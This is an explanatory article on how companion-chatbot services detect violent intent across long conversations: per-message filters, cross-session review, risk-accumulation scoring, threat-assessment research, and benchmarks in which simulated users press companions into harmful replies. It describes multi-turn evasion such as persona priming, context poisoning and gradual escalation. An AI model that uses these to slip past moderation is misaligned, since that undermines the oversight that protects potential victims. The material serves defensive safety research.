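# Moderating long companion-chatbot relationships across conversations and memory

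## How companion chats are moderated one message at a time

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that people use for an ongoing personal relationship or shared roleplay. It plays a lasting character, called a persona, and carries facts about the user from one chat to the next. Services built for this purpose include Character.AI, where users write and share characters, and Replika, which gives each user one customisable partner. People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini as companions. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI had more than 28 million monthly users by mid-2024 and that Replika had more than 30 million registered users.

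Many companion chats are stories, and some of the stories are violent. Companies moderate these chats by checking them against their rules and acting on violations. The usual check covers a single message, or a message and its reply. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that most current safety mechanisms evaluate each exchange alone and let the chat continue as long as no single exchange violates policy. This works for messages that are dangerous on their face, but much less well when someone who really intends to hurt a person reveals it a little at a time, over weeks, inside fiction that the service permits.

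### What a companion chatbot consists of

A companion chatbot uses a language model, a program that continues a text. The model itself stores no record of any user. Each time the user sends a message, software around the model puts together one long text and passes it to the model, which writes the character's next line.

The persona description usually opens that text. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues collected the descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI characters. Creators there must supply a name and a greeting, and can add a tagline, a description and a longer definition. Developers can also train a persona into the model. According to Deng and colleagues, this gives a more faithful character but takes too much data and computing for a service where users make their own characters.

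The recent chat comes next. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in a long relationship the oldest messages eventually drop out. Persistent memory makes up for part of this loss by storing facts about the user and bringing them into later conversations. Deng and colleagues built a research service modeled on Character.AI and gave each character a long-term memory and "retrieval-augmented generation". In this technique, software searches stored text for passages relevant to the new message and adds them to the model's input.

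The model that writes the reply may receive the persona, the last hundred messages and a fact from two months ago, while the filter running alongside it receives only one sentence.

### From a score to an action

That filter is often a per-message classifier, a separate model that takes a message and scores it for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide documents one that developers can use for free. It has thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. Each score is between 0 and 1 and expresses the classifier's confidence that the category applies, and a yes-or-no flag accompanies the scores. In the guide's example, the classifier gives a frame from a war film a score of 0.86 for violence and flags it. The flag is correct, because the category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, but it carries very little information about whether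 anyone is in danger.

The company that runs the service decides how to use the scores. OpenAI advises developers to treat them as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. A service might allow the message, have the chatbot refuse, warn the user, or flag the message or account for further checks. To choose between these, it sets a threshold *τ* and takes the action whenever the score *s* is at least *τ*.

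Vendors' moderation scores measure different things. Microsoft grades violent content by severity, as safe, low, medium or high, and customers choose the level at which flagging starts. Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models use the probability that content is unsafe, regardless of severity. In the documentation's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though the slashing is arguably worse. A calmly worded message about a grave matter could fall below a probability threshold for the same reason.

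Lowering the threshold for flagging a message catches more borderline cases but also produces more false positives, or harmless messages flagged as dangerous. Raising it does the reverse. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Moderation scores and flags*, a developer described an app that suspended any account after three flags, which led to far too many suspensions. The developer then switched to a cut-off of 0.5 on the raw scores, but the request "describe a ww2 battle" scored 0.6 for violence.

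High message volume pushes companies to set high thresholds for flagging. On a service that handles ten million harmless messages a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 100,000 wrong flags daily. Holding the rate that low can make a filter miss many more harmful messages. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined filters for images and text, and under a 1% limit a filter that reasons before it answers kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches). Nearly all of its scores were at 0 or 1, so there was no useful threshold in between. The figure comes from one filter and a different kind of content, so it doesn't carry over to companion chats, but the pressure to limit wrong flags is general. The customary cut-off of 0.5 is not always the best choice either. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test built around South-East Asian languages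 and cultures, two well-known filters did best with the cut-off near 0.1.

Adjusting the threshold trades missed harmful messages against false flags, but it cannot correct the order in which the classifier ranks messages. If a battle scene scores 0.6 and a real but quietly worded threat scores 0.2, every threshold that catches the threat also flags the battle scene.

### Why fiction services leave room for violence

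Battle scenes are common on roleplay services. Using a deliberately broad definition, *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classed 195,271 user conversations with chatbots, 34% of its collection, as requests for fiction. Kieserman and colleagues studied 1,468 of the most popular character descriptions on Character.AI and a random sample of 1,000. Violence featured in 22% of the popular descriptions and 12% of the random ones, though the language was seldom very graphic. About 8% of the popular characters belonged to the mafia or another criminal organisation, often as a love interest.

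Microsoft's severity scale rates violent scenes in fiction as low, provided the text has no glorification, endorsement or "mal-intent". Medium covers threats, fantasies about violent acts, and texts that depict perpetrators in a positive light. On a plain reading, that includes a charming mafia boyfriend. If a company that hosts thousands of such characters chose an ordinary setting and flagged content rated medium or above, it would flag its own characters, so it has good reason to flag only content rated high. That setting should still catch an explicit plan for an attack, but it would also let through the threats and violent fantasies rated medium.

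Other services use written rules instead of numbers to make the same allowance for fiction. JanitorAI's June 2026 *Violence* guidelines permit murder, kidnapping and stalking in roleplay when the scenario is "clearly fictional" and has no basis in real events, and forbid crime content that targets real individuals. Character.AI's community guidelines, as preserved in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content* record from May 2026, encourage "bold storytelling" and prohibit promoting or depicting real-world violence. Google gives video game dialogue as a reason for a developer to allow more content rated as dangerous. It leaves its adjustable filters off by default on recent models, on the grounds that the model's own training covers most uses.

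AI Dungeon, a text-adventure service, has the most permissive of these policies. Its *How does content moderation work?* promises that private single-player stories are "never moderated", with no flags, suspensions or bans. The AI has limits on what it will generate, aimed at the sexual exploitation of children, but a player who runs into them faces no consequences and no human reviews the case.

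All these policies assume that the user is sincerely writing fiction and will keep doing so. When a character vows to kill the villain, the service assumes that the vow belongs to the character and that the villain does not exist. This is presumably true for nearly all writers, but a single message seldom contains the facts needed to check it. JanitorAI's ban on targeting real people is sensible, but a classifier given only one line of dialogue cannot determine whether "Colin" is a real person. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, includes a sample policy for gaming and creative platforms that goes further, allowing real violence when it appears together with a fictional context, such as a game screenshot laid over real footage.

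### The reply and the person behind the request

Many services use a guard model instead of or alongside a simple classifier. A guard model is a language model trained to label chat content as safe or unsafe, and it can take in one message or a whole transcript. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical family of guard models. The main version receives a written policy and the dialogue so far, then labels the user's latest request or the chatbot's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe. The middle label makes the threshold adjustable, because strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe. Which mode performs better depends on the test set. On user requests in one public test set, the largest model scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode, while on another it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. These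 are F1 scores, which run to 100 and combine missed items with wrong flags. The people who labelled the two test sets apparently had different standards for what counts as unsafe.

Guard models exist mainly to keep a chatbot's output safe. Qwen3Guard flags replies that contain harmful information or advice, and user messages that raise harmful topics or try to draw an unsafe response out of the chatbot. Detecting violent intent, meaning a user's real intention to hurt another person, is a different task. A harmless novelist can get a chatbot to write a gory scene that may well break a rule, while a man who means to hurt a colleague can get a string of mild, sympathetic replies that are all safe.

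A moderation model can use earlier messages as context and still label only one message. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model specifically for companion chats. It takes in the dialogue so far but labels only the chatbot's latest reply, as safe or as one of thirteen kinds of harm, such as manipulation or physical aggression.

OpenAI's categories include one for self-harm intent, which applies when the speaker expresses that they are harming themselves or mean to, but none for intent to commit violence against others. The nearest categories cover threatening harassment and instructions for violent crime, and neither separates a user's own purpose from a character's. Fiction makes that distinction harder to draw. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that its guard model's wrong flags came mostly from trigger words in harmless settings, and that its main weakness in detecting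 harmful requests was with those presented as roleplay or elaborate stories.

### Message, conversation and history

A reviewer, human or automated, can assess one message, one whole conversation, or the user's history across separate conversations. The following example, including its scores, is invented to show how much this choice matters. Owen works in a warehouse office and writes a revenge thriller with a companion persona called Vera, a retired detective. He sometimes also talks to Vera about his day, in a separate chat.

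| Week | Chat | What Owen writes | Violence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Story | The hero swears that the foreman who humiliated him will die for it | 0.71 |
| 2 | Daily talk | A colleague, Colin, took credit for Owen's work again | 0.03 |
| 3 | Story | The foreman gets a name, Colin | 0.02 |
| 4 | Story | Colin leaves by the side door at ten past six on Thursdays and walks to his car alone | 0.04 |
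| 5 | Story | The hero will be there on Thursday | 0.18 |

Suppose the service hosts dark fiction and flags violence at 0.8. Checking each message separately, the classifier flags nothing. At 0.5 it would flag week 1, which is stock thriller material unrelated to the real Colin. It would flag week 5 only at a threshold below 0.2, which would also flag a large part of everything written on the service. The most important evidence is probably the line about the side door, which contains no violence.

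Conversation-level moderation judges the story chat as a whole, including how it changes over time. A reviewer can now see that the villain gets a name, then a timetable, then an appointment. This progression deserves attention, but a competent thriller writer also adds such details on purpose, and nothing in the chat shows that Colin is a real person.

Scoring each exchange separately is sometimes not much worse than scoring the whole conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored chatbots in mental-health conversations both ways, and the average score for single exchanges closely tracked the score for the full conversation. But the framework rated the chatbot's conduct, not the user's intentions, and its scores for single exchanges could not reflect how earlier context changes the meaning of a later exchange. In the example of Owen's side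 door, nearly all the meaning comes from earlier context.

Only cross-session review, which connects evidence from a user's separate conversations, lets a reviewer compare week 2 with week 4. The reviewer can then see that the villain shares a name with a colleague Owen resents, and that the story may have been prohibited since week 3 under a rule like JanitorAI's. The history doesn't prove violent intent. People put colleagues they hate into stories to relieve their anger, and Owen may have made up the timetable. A reviewer would want to know whether the real Colin leaves by that door on Thursdays, and whether Owen has acted on any of this outside the story.

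The chatbot may already have made the connection. If its persistent memory holds a note that Colin is the colleague who takes credit, the software can retrieve that note while Vera is helping with the ambush scene, but the classifier scores only the new message and never receives the note. For a reviewer to use the same fact, the company has to keep the week 2 chat, link it to Owen's account and let a person or program read it, which AI Dungeon's promise about private stories rules out.

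## Why harmless-looking messages can add up to evidence of intent

Researchers have formally defined cases like Owen's side door, where the evidence is in the surrounding lines. Probability theory offers a way to calculate how much evidence several weak signs provide together.

### A definition of accumulated risk

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* calls the problem Conversational Risk Accumulation. Its definition covers a session *S*, an ordered series of turns *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, each consisting of a user's message and the chatbot's reply. One function, *g*, scores a turn from 0 to 1 on its own. A second function, *G*, scores the turn in the light of everything before it. Risk accumulates in a session when three conditions hold:

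- *y*(*S*) = 1, meaning that the session as a whole violates the policy;
- max *g*(*t*ᵢ) < *τ*, meaning that even the riskiest turn, scored alone, stays below the per-turn threshold;
- max *G*(*t*ᵢ | earlier turns) ≥ *θ*, meaning that the score with history reaches its own threshold at some point.

Owen's story chat meets the second condition if the service flags violence at 0.8, because his highest score was 0.71. A function that detected the villain acquiring a name, a timetable and an appointment could well meet the third. The first condition is more doubtful. It concerns whether the chat violates policy, not whether Owen intends violence, so *y*(*S*) equals 1 if the story breaks a rule against targeting real people, even if Owen would never touch Colin.

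The third condition is weak because it requires only that some suitable *G* exists, and a function that gave every conversation a high score would qualify. *G* becomes useful when it also stays below *θ* on harmless conversations, which is why the paper's test set matches its unsafe sessions with harmless ones on the same topics.

*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reports a similar problem with picture stories, in which a user requests images that look innocent individually but convey hatred in sequence. Judging a single prompt or image was not enough. The paper recommends that providers keep the user's inputs in order and assess their combined meaning before generating each new picture. Companion fiction is a close parallel, but anyone who sees all the panels of a picture story can see the hateful message. Violent intent can't be read from the text of companion fiction in the same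 way, because Owen and a harmless novelist could write the same lines word for word.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) simulates users who each have a goal, labelled benign or malicious, and reason about it privately. A monitor must infer the goal from the conversation alone, and at each turn its response can range from no action to a probing question or a refusal. This set-up fits violent intent well, except that the goal never changes. A real user may start out writing about violence and begin to intend it in week six, or may arrive furious and calm down through writing.

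### Which kinds of accumulation fit a companion relationship

Of the five threat types in the Conversational Risk Accumulation framework, intent drift fits a companion relationship best. The session starts with something routine and moves towards a prohibited goal through small shifts, each reasonable in context. An example would be a revenge story that slowly turns into a rehearsal for real revenge.

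Aggregation leakage partly fits this case. It occurs when a user asks for harmless facts about a person over time, and the combined answers make it possible to identify or target that person. In a companion chat, the user mostly supplies the facts, as Owen does when he tells Vera about Colin. The resulting profile is similar, though, and may show what the user has been finding out.

Behavioral conditioning means wearing down the chatbot's refusals by rephrasing and escalating a request. It matters less on a service where the chatbot rarely refuses requests involving violence. An enlarged version of the test set adds a related pattern, persona priming, in which the user gets the chatbot to play an unrestricted character and then makes the harmful request within that role. Companion services supply the character from the start, so the user doesn't have to set it up.

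Fragmentation and context poisoning don't explain well how harmless-looking messages can show intent. In fragmentation, a user breaks a forbidden procedure into innocent technical questions. This matters for explosives but hardly matters for someone who plans to wait by a car with a knife, because that plan requires little technical knowledge. In context poisoning, a user plants misleading instructions in the chat history to loosen the chatbot's rules, which reveals little about any plan to hurt someone.

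*Magnet* (2026) rejects tracking intent because benign framing disguises it too easily. It instead tracks capability, meaning the concrete outputs a user has collected across sessions. This seems right for fragmentation, because a set of answers that forms a working recipe is dangerous whoever holds it. It helps much less with Owen, who needs no technical knowledge from Vera to hurt a colleague. The objection to tracking intent still has force in his case, since fiction disguises intent about as well as any benign framing can, but with this kind of violence there may be little except intent to look for.

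### Three signals and their weighted sum

To build a score that uses history, the framework combines three signals. The first is drift from the opening topic. Software converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If *e*₀ is the embedding of the user's declared aim at the start and *e*ₜ that of a summary of the conversation at turn *t*, then

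*S*₁(*t*) = 1 − (*e*₀ · *e*ₜ) / (‖*e*₀‖ ‖*e*ₜ‖)

This is the cosine distance between the two. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The second signal measures accumulated sensitive information. For each person or organisation *k* in the conversation, the software keeps a list of possible attributes. For a person these are name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each attribute that comes out adds a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. With *w*ₖ as the total weight so far and *a*ₖ as the fraction of attributes known,

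*S*₂(*t*) = Σ *w*ₖ *a*ₖ² / Σ *w*ₖ(max)

Because of the square, a nearly complete profile counts for much more than an isolated fact. Suppose that Colin's name, employer and role are public (0.05 each) and that his location, schedule and contact details are confidential (0.20 each), for a maximum of 0.75. With name, location and schedule known, *S*₂ is 0.45 × 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.15. Adding the employer, a public fact, nearly doubles it to 0.30, which is above the 0.20 threshold for a soft warning in the reference settings.

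Two features weaken this signal in fiction. The denominator sums over everyone in the conversation, so if the thriller has ten more characters known only by name, *S*₂ falls from 0.30 to about 0.03. The software also takes its facts from the chatbot's replies, because the designers were worried about assistants that give away data, so Owen's line about the side door counts only if Vera repeats it.

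The third signal tracks falling refusals. A simple classifier marks each reply as 1 if the chatbot refuses or hedges and 0 if it complies. The software fits a straight line through the marks in a recent window, six turns by default, and takes the slope with its sign reversed:

*S*₃(*t*) = −slope of refusals over the window

*S*₃ is positive when the chatbot refuses less and less. On a service that permits dark fiction, Vera may never refuse, which would make the line flat and the signal uninformative.

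The last step puts the signals on a common scale and adds them. Drift is halved, and *S*₃ goes through a logistic curve that turns any slope into a number between 0 and 1. With tildes for the rescaled values and the default weights, the score is

*CRA*(*t*) = 0.35 *S̃*₁(*t*) + 0.45 *S*₂(*t*) + 0.20 *S̃*₃(*t*)

and the reference settings give a warning at 0.45. The logistic curve turns a flat slope into 0.5, so a companion that never refuses adds a constant 0.10 to every conversation, murderous or not. The designers expect each operator to choose its own weights. They keep the sum mainly to show which signal moved, and leave detection to a small trained network.

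### Stories are meant to drift

Drift from the opening topic makes sense as a warning sign for a customer-service assistant, whose users arrive with a stated purpose. If a conversation about a refund turns to an employee's home address, something has gone wrong. Companion chats have no such purpose to compare later messages against. They often open with a greeting, and a good story moves on from where it began. A romance that moves from a café to a space station to a funeral would drift far from its opening without endangering anyone.

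The signal also misses conversations that may be turning dangerous. Owen begins with a hero who wants a foreman dead and ends with a hero who is about to kill one. The topic barely changes, so his drift stays low while the details turn from invented to possibly real. In the framework's own tests, drift followed the variety of topics more than harm, so much so that the weighted sum ranked ordinary chats above gradual attacks of equal length. The persona-priming sessions evaded the signal by staying in character.

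For company systems that retrieve documents, the paper suggests measuring drift from those documents instead of from the user's opening. The nearest equivalent for a companion would be the persona description. That might work for a persona who runs a bakery, but Vera is a retired detective, so talk of murder would always be close to her description.

In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and Jiao (2025) track emotion instead of topic. Their method, GAUGE, measures the probability of words expressing sadness, anger and other emotions as the model writes its reply, then compares the pattern with one learned from dialogues labelled safe or harmful. They designed it to detect when a chatbot deepens a user's distress and tested it on single exchanges, so their results offer no direct evidence about violence or about weeks of chat. They also warn that a supportive reply such as "I understand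 why you feel hopeless" may score as high risk. A thriller full of rage and fear would presumably be prone to the same error.

### What ten weak signs are worth

Suppose that a reviewer could say how much each message counts. The natural measure is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a user with violent intent would send the message, divided by the probability that a harmless user would. A ratio of 3 means that the message is three times likelier from a dangerous user. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule says to multiply:

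odds after the messages = odds before × *LR*₁ × *LR*₂ × … × *LR*ₙ

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. Before anyone looks at a user's chats, the assumed chance that the user has violent intent is the base rate, 1 in 100,000.

| Messages | Combined ratio | Chance that the user is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a ratio of 3 | 3 | About 3 in 100,000 |
| Ten, each with a ratio of 3 | 59,049 | About 37% |
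| Ten, each with a ratio of 1.2 | 6.2 | About 6 in 100,000 |

The second row supports reading whole conversations. No single message in it would justify a second look, but together the messages raise the chance of harmful intent from almost zero to more than one in three.

The third row shows how fiction changes that case. A likelihood ratio depends on how often harmless users write a message, as well as how often dangerous ones do. Hardly any harmless person on a forum for warehouse staff writes that he will be waiting by the side door on Thursday, but plenty of people write such things on a service full of thriller writers, so the denominator grows and the ratio falls towards 1. It takes 11 messages to pass even odds when each has a ratio of 3, and 64 when each has a ratio of 1.2.

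Sixty-four messages is not many in a relationship that lasts for months, and simply multiplying the messages' ratios would eventually make nearly any devoted thriller writer look like a killer. This is partly because a filter that collects only alarming messages leaves out those that are more likely to come from a harmless user. Those messages have ratios below 1, and one with a ratio of one third cancels one with a ratio of 3. If Owen steps out of the story to ask Vera whether the ambush is too predictable, that should count in his favour.

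### Messages from one plot are not independent

The larger error is multiplying the separate ratios. That is valid only if earlier messages don't change the probability of later ones, both among harmless users and among dangerous ones. In stories, they often do. Once a writer has decided on a revenge plot, the oath, the weapon, the stake-out and the ambush tend to follow, whether the writer is harmless or dangerous. The ten messages may all reflect that one decision, and counting it ten times greatly overstates the evidence.

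The correct ratio for each message takes the earlier ones as given:

*LR*ᵢ = P(*m*ᵢ | dangerous, *m*₁ … *m*ᵢ₋₁) / P(*m*ᵢ | harmless, *m*₁ … *m*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the first revenge message has a ratio of 3 and each of the next nine, given the plot so far, has a ratio of only 1.1. The combined ratio is then about 7, and the chance that the user is dangerous is about 7 in 100,000, far below 37%. The chatbot makes the messages more dependent on each other because it writes half the story. If Vera proposed the stake-out and Owen went along with it, his reply is evidence of little more than a willingness to continue the story.

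Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. Owen's complaint about Colin has a ratio close to 1, because harmless people often complain about colleagues. Naming a villain Colin also has a ratio close to 1. The match between the two is stronger evidence than either alone. If one dangerous user in five names a victim after a hated colleague, and one harmless writer in fifty does, the match alone has a ratio of 10. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate why a reviewer should look for facts that connect the story to something outside it, and give little weight to further scenes of the same kind.

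Mary Ellen O'Toole's 2000 study of school shootings for the FBI notes that many adolescents write about violence and death, and accepts that this can reflect a harmless and creative fantasy life. The warning sign it describes is that some return to these themes whatever the subject, assignment or joke. One student who had to bake something for a home economics class made a cake in the shape of a gun. On a companion service, a user with five violent stories may simply like the genre, so the stories are not five independent signs. Violence that keeps coming up when the user is talking about work or dinner is harder to explain as a taste in fiction.

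### Signs that reach outside the story

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is likely to attack a particular target. The police, schools and clinicians who do it have long dealt with people who talk about violence without intending it. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguishes making a threat from posing one, since many people do only the first and some do only the second. People who pose a threat consider, plan and prepare an attack, and these activities leave traces.

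Even outside fiction, most threats are not followed by an attack. Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2025), in *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, examined 14,126 cases from Florida schools. An attack followed in 1,533 of them, or 10.9%, and 38 cases involved a serious injury. Some of the other threats may not have led to an attack because the school intervened. Threats in roleplay are presumably much less likely to lead to one, because the character makes them.

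#### Leakage and its missing denominator

*The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) defines leakage as telling a third party about an intent to harm a target. The definition covers diaries, blogs, text messages and media not yet invented, so a companion chat plausibly qualifies. Attackers often leak their intent, as 67% did in one sample of 30 adult mass murderers. Direct threats to the target were much rarer, and none of 43 people who attacked or assassinated American public figures made one. A filter that looks for open threats may therefore miss the messages that reveal intent.

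These percentages give only the numerator of a likelihood ratio. As Meloy and O'Toole stress, the studies start from known attackers and have no comparison groups, so they don't show how often people say similar things and never act. Suppose 67% of future attackers would leak their intent to a chatbot. If one in 1,000 harmless users wrote something indistinguishable, the ratio would be 670. If half the harmless users of a thriller service did, the ratio would be about 1.3.

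Five months before Charles Whitman shot people from the clock tower of the University of Texas in 1966, he told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about going up there with a deer rifle. The psychiatrist did not act, and later explained that other students made similar references to violence. He was treating the remark as having a ratio near 1, about as likely to come from a student who would not attack as from one who would. But Whitman had also told him that he had beaten his wife twice, which was evidence of actual violence, separate from the fantasy. Meloy and O'Toole advise assessors to weigh leakage alongside everything else the person is doing, and warn that judging a single example in isolation will probably lead to a wrong result.

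#### Names, places and dates

Detail matters more than anger in judging how serious a threat is. The FBI study treats specific, plausible details, such as the victim, weapon, time and place, as critical because they suggest that planning has already begun. It reports no established link between a threat's emotional intensity and the risk that someone will carry it out. A student's threat to detonate hundreds of pounds of plutonium in the auditorium is specific but too implausible to be serious, because no student could get the plutonium.

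This advice needs to be amended for fiction, because thriller writers add such details on purpose. The test is whether the details are true, since a story works just as well with an invented side door, car park and ten-past-six departure, but an ambush needs real ones.

Van Brunt (2015), in *Violence Risk Assessment of the Written Word (VRAW2)*, tries to turn this into a scoring guide for worrying emails, letters and stories. For one item, "reality crossover", the assessor checks whether names in the story sound like real ones, and for another, whether a fictional castle with a moat resembles the student union. The guide has five factors, each with five items worth 0 to 2 points, and a factor counts as present at 5 points. Under "action and time imperative", Owen's text gets 2 points for a place, 2 for a time, and none for weapons, obstacles or ultimatums, so it falls one point short. An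 ordinary commando story scores 6 on a different factor because it has an avenging hero, contemptible enemies and military language. Van Brunt offers the guide as a way to structure thinking alongside other information, and says that no tool can accurately predict violence from a writing sample.

Dates and places can also belong to a fantasy. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, discussed kidnapping, torturing and eating women with about 24 people online. According to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Valle*, the government conceded that 21 of these exchanges were fantasy roleplay and prosecuted over the other three, in which the men had discussed dates and locations. But the men never tried to meet, and Valle lied about important details, claimed resources he didn't have, and refused to give the names and addresses that would have let the others find the women.

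A jury convicted Valle of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2015. As quoted in Justia's *United States v. Valle* (2015), the link between fantasy and intent is "too tenuous" for fantasy alone to prove anything. Judge Barrington Parker wrote in the case that the line between the two still exists and has to be "rationally discernible". A company deciding whether a person should read a chat needs far less certainty than a criminal court, but the case still shows the risk of treating a date and a place as decisive without checking whether they correspond to anything.

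#### Logistics and steps taken offline

Roleplayers often step out of character to discuss the plot or their day. A question they ask out of character about real arrangements is stronger evidence of intent than the same words in dialogue, because the answer isn't necessary for the story. If Owen asked Vera, outside the thriller, whether a warehouse camera would cover the side door after six, a reviewer could less easily attribute the question to the plot. The question still wouldn't prove intent, because writers research real places. A user can also hide a practical question inside a scene.

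Steps taken in the real world carry the most weight. Fein and colleagues tell investigators to look for behaviours such as getting or practising with weapons, following or approaching a target, and having considered or attempted harm before. They also ask whether the person seems to be moving towards an attack or away from one, which can sometimes be judged from a series of dated messages but not from one alarming scene.

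George Sodini, who killed three women at a gym in Pennsylvania in August 2009, left such a series on his blog. Meloy and O'Toole quote entries spanning nine months. In January he wrote that he had brought loaded guns and lost his nerve, and the day before the attack he wrote that he had taken time off work to practise his routine. These entries report separate actions on separate days, so they are much closer to independent evidence than ten scenes from one plot.

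Threat assessors can check reports of this kind. Fein and colleagues advise them to consult relatives, co-workers, neighbours and official records, and sometimes to interview the person. Someone who reviews companion chats usually has only what the user typed. If Owen writes that he bought a knife on Saturday, he may be describing a real purchase or writing part of a story.

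## What detectors catch when they read whole simulated conversations

Researchers who script a simulated user know what that user wants, so they can count how often a detector identifies the intent correctly. Real companion chats seldom come with a record of the user's intent. The simulations differ a good deal in what they count, but most grade the chatbot's replies rather than the user's intent.

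### A simulated user who keeps pressing

CompanionSafe, which Liao and colleagues released in October 2026, combines a test of companion chatbots called CompanionEval with a guard model they trained on the test's results.

CompanionEval has 100 settings for each of thirteen kinds of harm, from physical aggression to infidelity. Each setting consists of a user profile, a companion character matched to that user, and a two-sentence scenario aimed at one specific harmful behavior. Software assembled the profiles from 23 attributes, such as age, mood and number of close friends. A language model then removed impossible combinations, such as a married schoolchild.

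One language model plays the user and another plays the companion. The user model is instructed to draw out a specific harm and to keep pressing when the companion deflects or tries to calm things down. The companion model receives only its character card and the chat so far. A third model, the judge, reads the finished dialogue and labels it unsafe if the companion commits the targeted harm in any reply. On 390 dialogues, the judge's labels agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.95, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

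Ten models played the companion. Each was run in every setting at four dialogue lengths, with a new dialogue each time. The table shows the percentage of dialogues with an unsafe reply, averaged across the ten models and separately for three of them.

| Turns | Average | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.80 | 1.24 | 16.93 | 23.02 |
| 3 | 19.71 | 3.50 | 35.08 | 40.49 |
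| 5 | 25.08 | 5.09 | 44.05 | 51.30 |
| 7 | 28.14 | 5.39 | 49.84 | 57.91 |

Among the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, 83.58% first became unsafe after the first turn, and 43.56% after the third. This is a good reason to test companions over several turns, since a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed most of these failures. The differences between models are large enough, though, that the choice of model matters more than the length of the chat.

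One unsafe reply is enough to make a dialogue unsafe, so a longer dialogue has more chances to fail. The rise from 9.80% to 28.14% therefore doesn't show that a companion's replies become less safe as the chat goes on. If every reply had an independent 9.80% chance of being unsafe, about 51% of seven-turn dialogues would contain at least one unsafe reply. The actual 28.14% is well below that, presumably because some settings are hard for a model throughout a dialogue and others are easy.

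The rates also depend on which model plays the user. In a trial on 130 settings, the share of unsafe dialogues ranged from 5.13% with GPT-4o mini as the user to 18.65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini for the main experiment because it led to the most failures. This makes sense for a stress test, but 28.14% does not estimate how often companions misbehave with ordinary users.

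The judge's instructions treat the user's messages as context and never as violations, so a user who describes a plan for a real ambush doesn't make the dialogue unsafe. If the companion narrates a fight scene, however, that can make it unsafe, because the definition of physical aggression includes simulating violence towards another person. The definition of misinformation exempts ordinary in-character speech in roleplay, but the definition of physical aggression doesn't.

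### Training a guard on the first unsafe reply

Liao and colleagues used the failures from CompanionEval to train CompanionGuard, a version of Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3. In each unsafe dialogue, they located the first offending turn *t*, the earliest reply that the judge had quoted as evidence. The dialogue up to and including turn *t* became an unsafe example, and the dialogue up to turn *t* − 1 became a safe one. They discarded everything after turn *t*. Because the two examples differ only in their last exchange, the model has to learn what went wrong there and can't simply associate a grim topic with the label "unsafe".

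CompanionGuard wrongly flagged 27.05% of the safe test examples, while a version trained on full dialogues wrongly flagged 45.90%.

The method relies on the judge to find the first unsafe reply, and the judge may not always do so. It placed the failure at the first reply in only 16.42% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues. That is under 5% of all seven-turn dialogues, or about half the failure rate of the one-turn dialogues. The judge may sometimes quote the most blatant unsafe reply and miss an earlier one. If so, some of the "safe" training examples would end in an unsafe reply.

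CompanionGuard's main result is a macro-F1 of 68.31. Liao and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the thirteen harms and the label "safe", so a rare harm counts as much as a common one. With the same written policy, OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 37.36. Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, scored 57.21.

About 44% of CompanionGuard's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard comes from four harms that a companion can do to its own user: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. Guard models built for general use had little training on these harms. A company worried about violence towards other people would benefit less from CompanionGuard than the overall lead suggests.

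CompanionGuard had an F1 of 77.46 on the simpler question of whether a reply is unsafe at all, slightly below Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A filter that flagged every example would have scored 76.2, because 528 of the 857 test examples were unsafe. The raw counts, calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rate, are more informative: CompanionGuard caught 390 of the 528 unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 89 of the 329 safe ones.

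CompanionGuard's false-positive rate of 27.05% would be far too high for a live service, but it could be much lower on ordinary chats because the safe test examples were unusually difficult. Nearly all came from dialogues in which a simulated user was pressing for something harmful and was one turn away from getting it. Some of the 89 wrong flags may also be real violations, because the judge looked only for the targeted harm, while CompanionGuard checks for all thirteen kinds.

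Liao and colleagues also tested CompanionGuard on two collections of real companion conversations. It did better than Llama Guard 3 with the same policy, but its F1 fell to 59.32 on 2,123 Replika chats that users had posted on Reddit and to 41.96 on a second set of 1,391 conversations. Flagging everything would have scored higher on both, at 87.7 and 46.4. What the detector learned from simulated users evidently transfers only partly to real ones.

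The dialogues are also short compared with a long relationship. Seven turns take a few minutes, and CompanionGuard's training capped each dialogue at 8,192 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 6,000 English words. Someone who writes a thriller with a companion every evening would presumably pass that limit within days. To apply a guard like this to a relationship of several months, a company would have to split or summarise the history, and neither the training nor the tests included that step.

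### Ranking sessions against harmless twins

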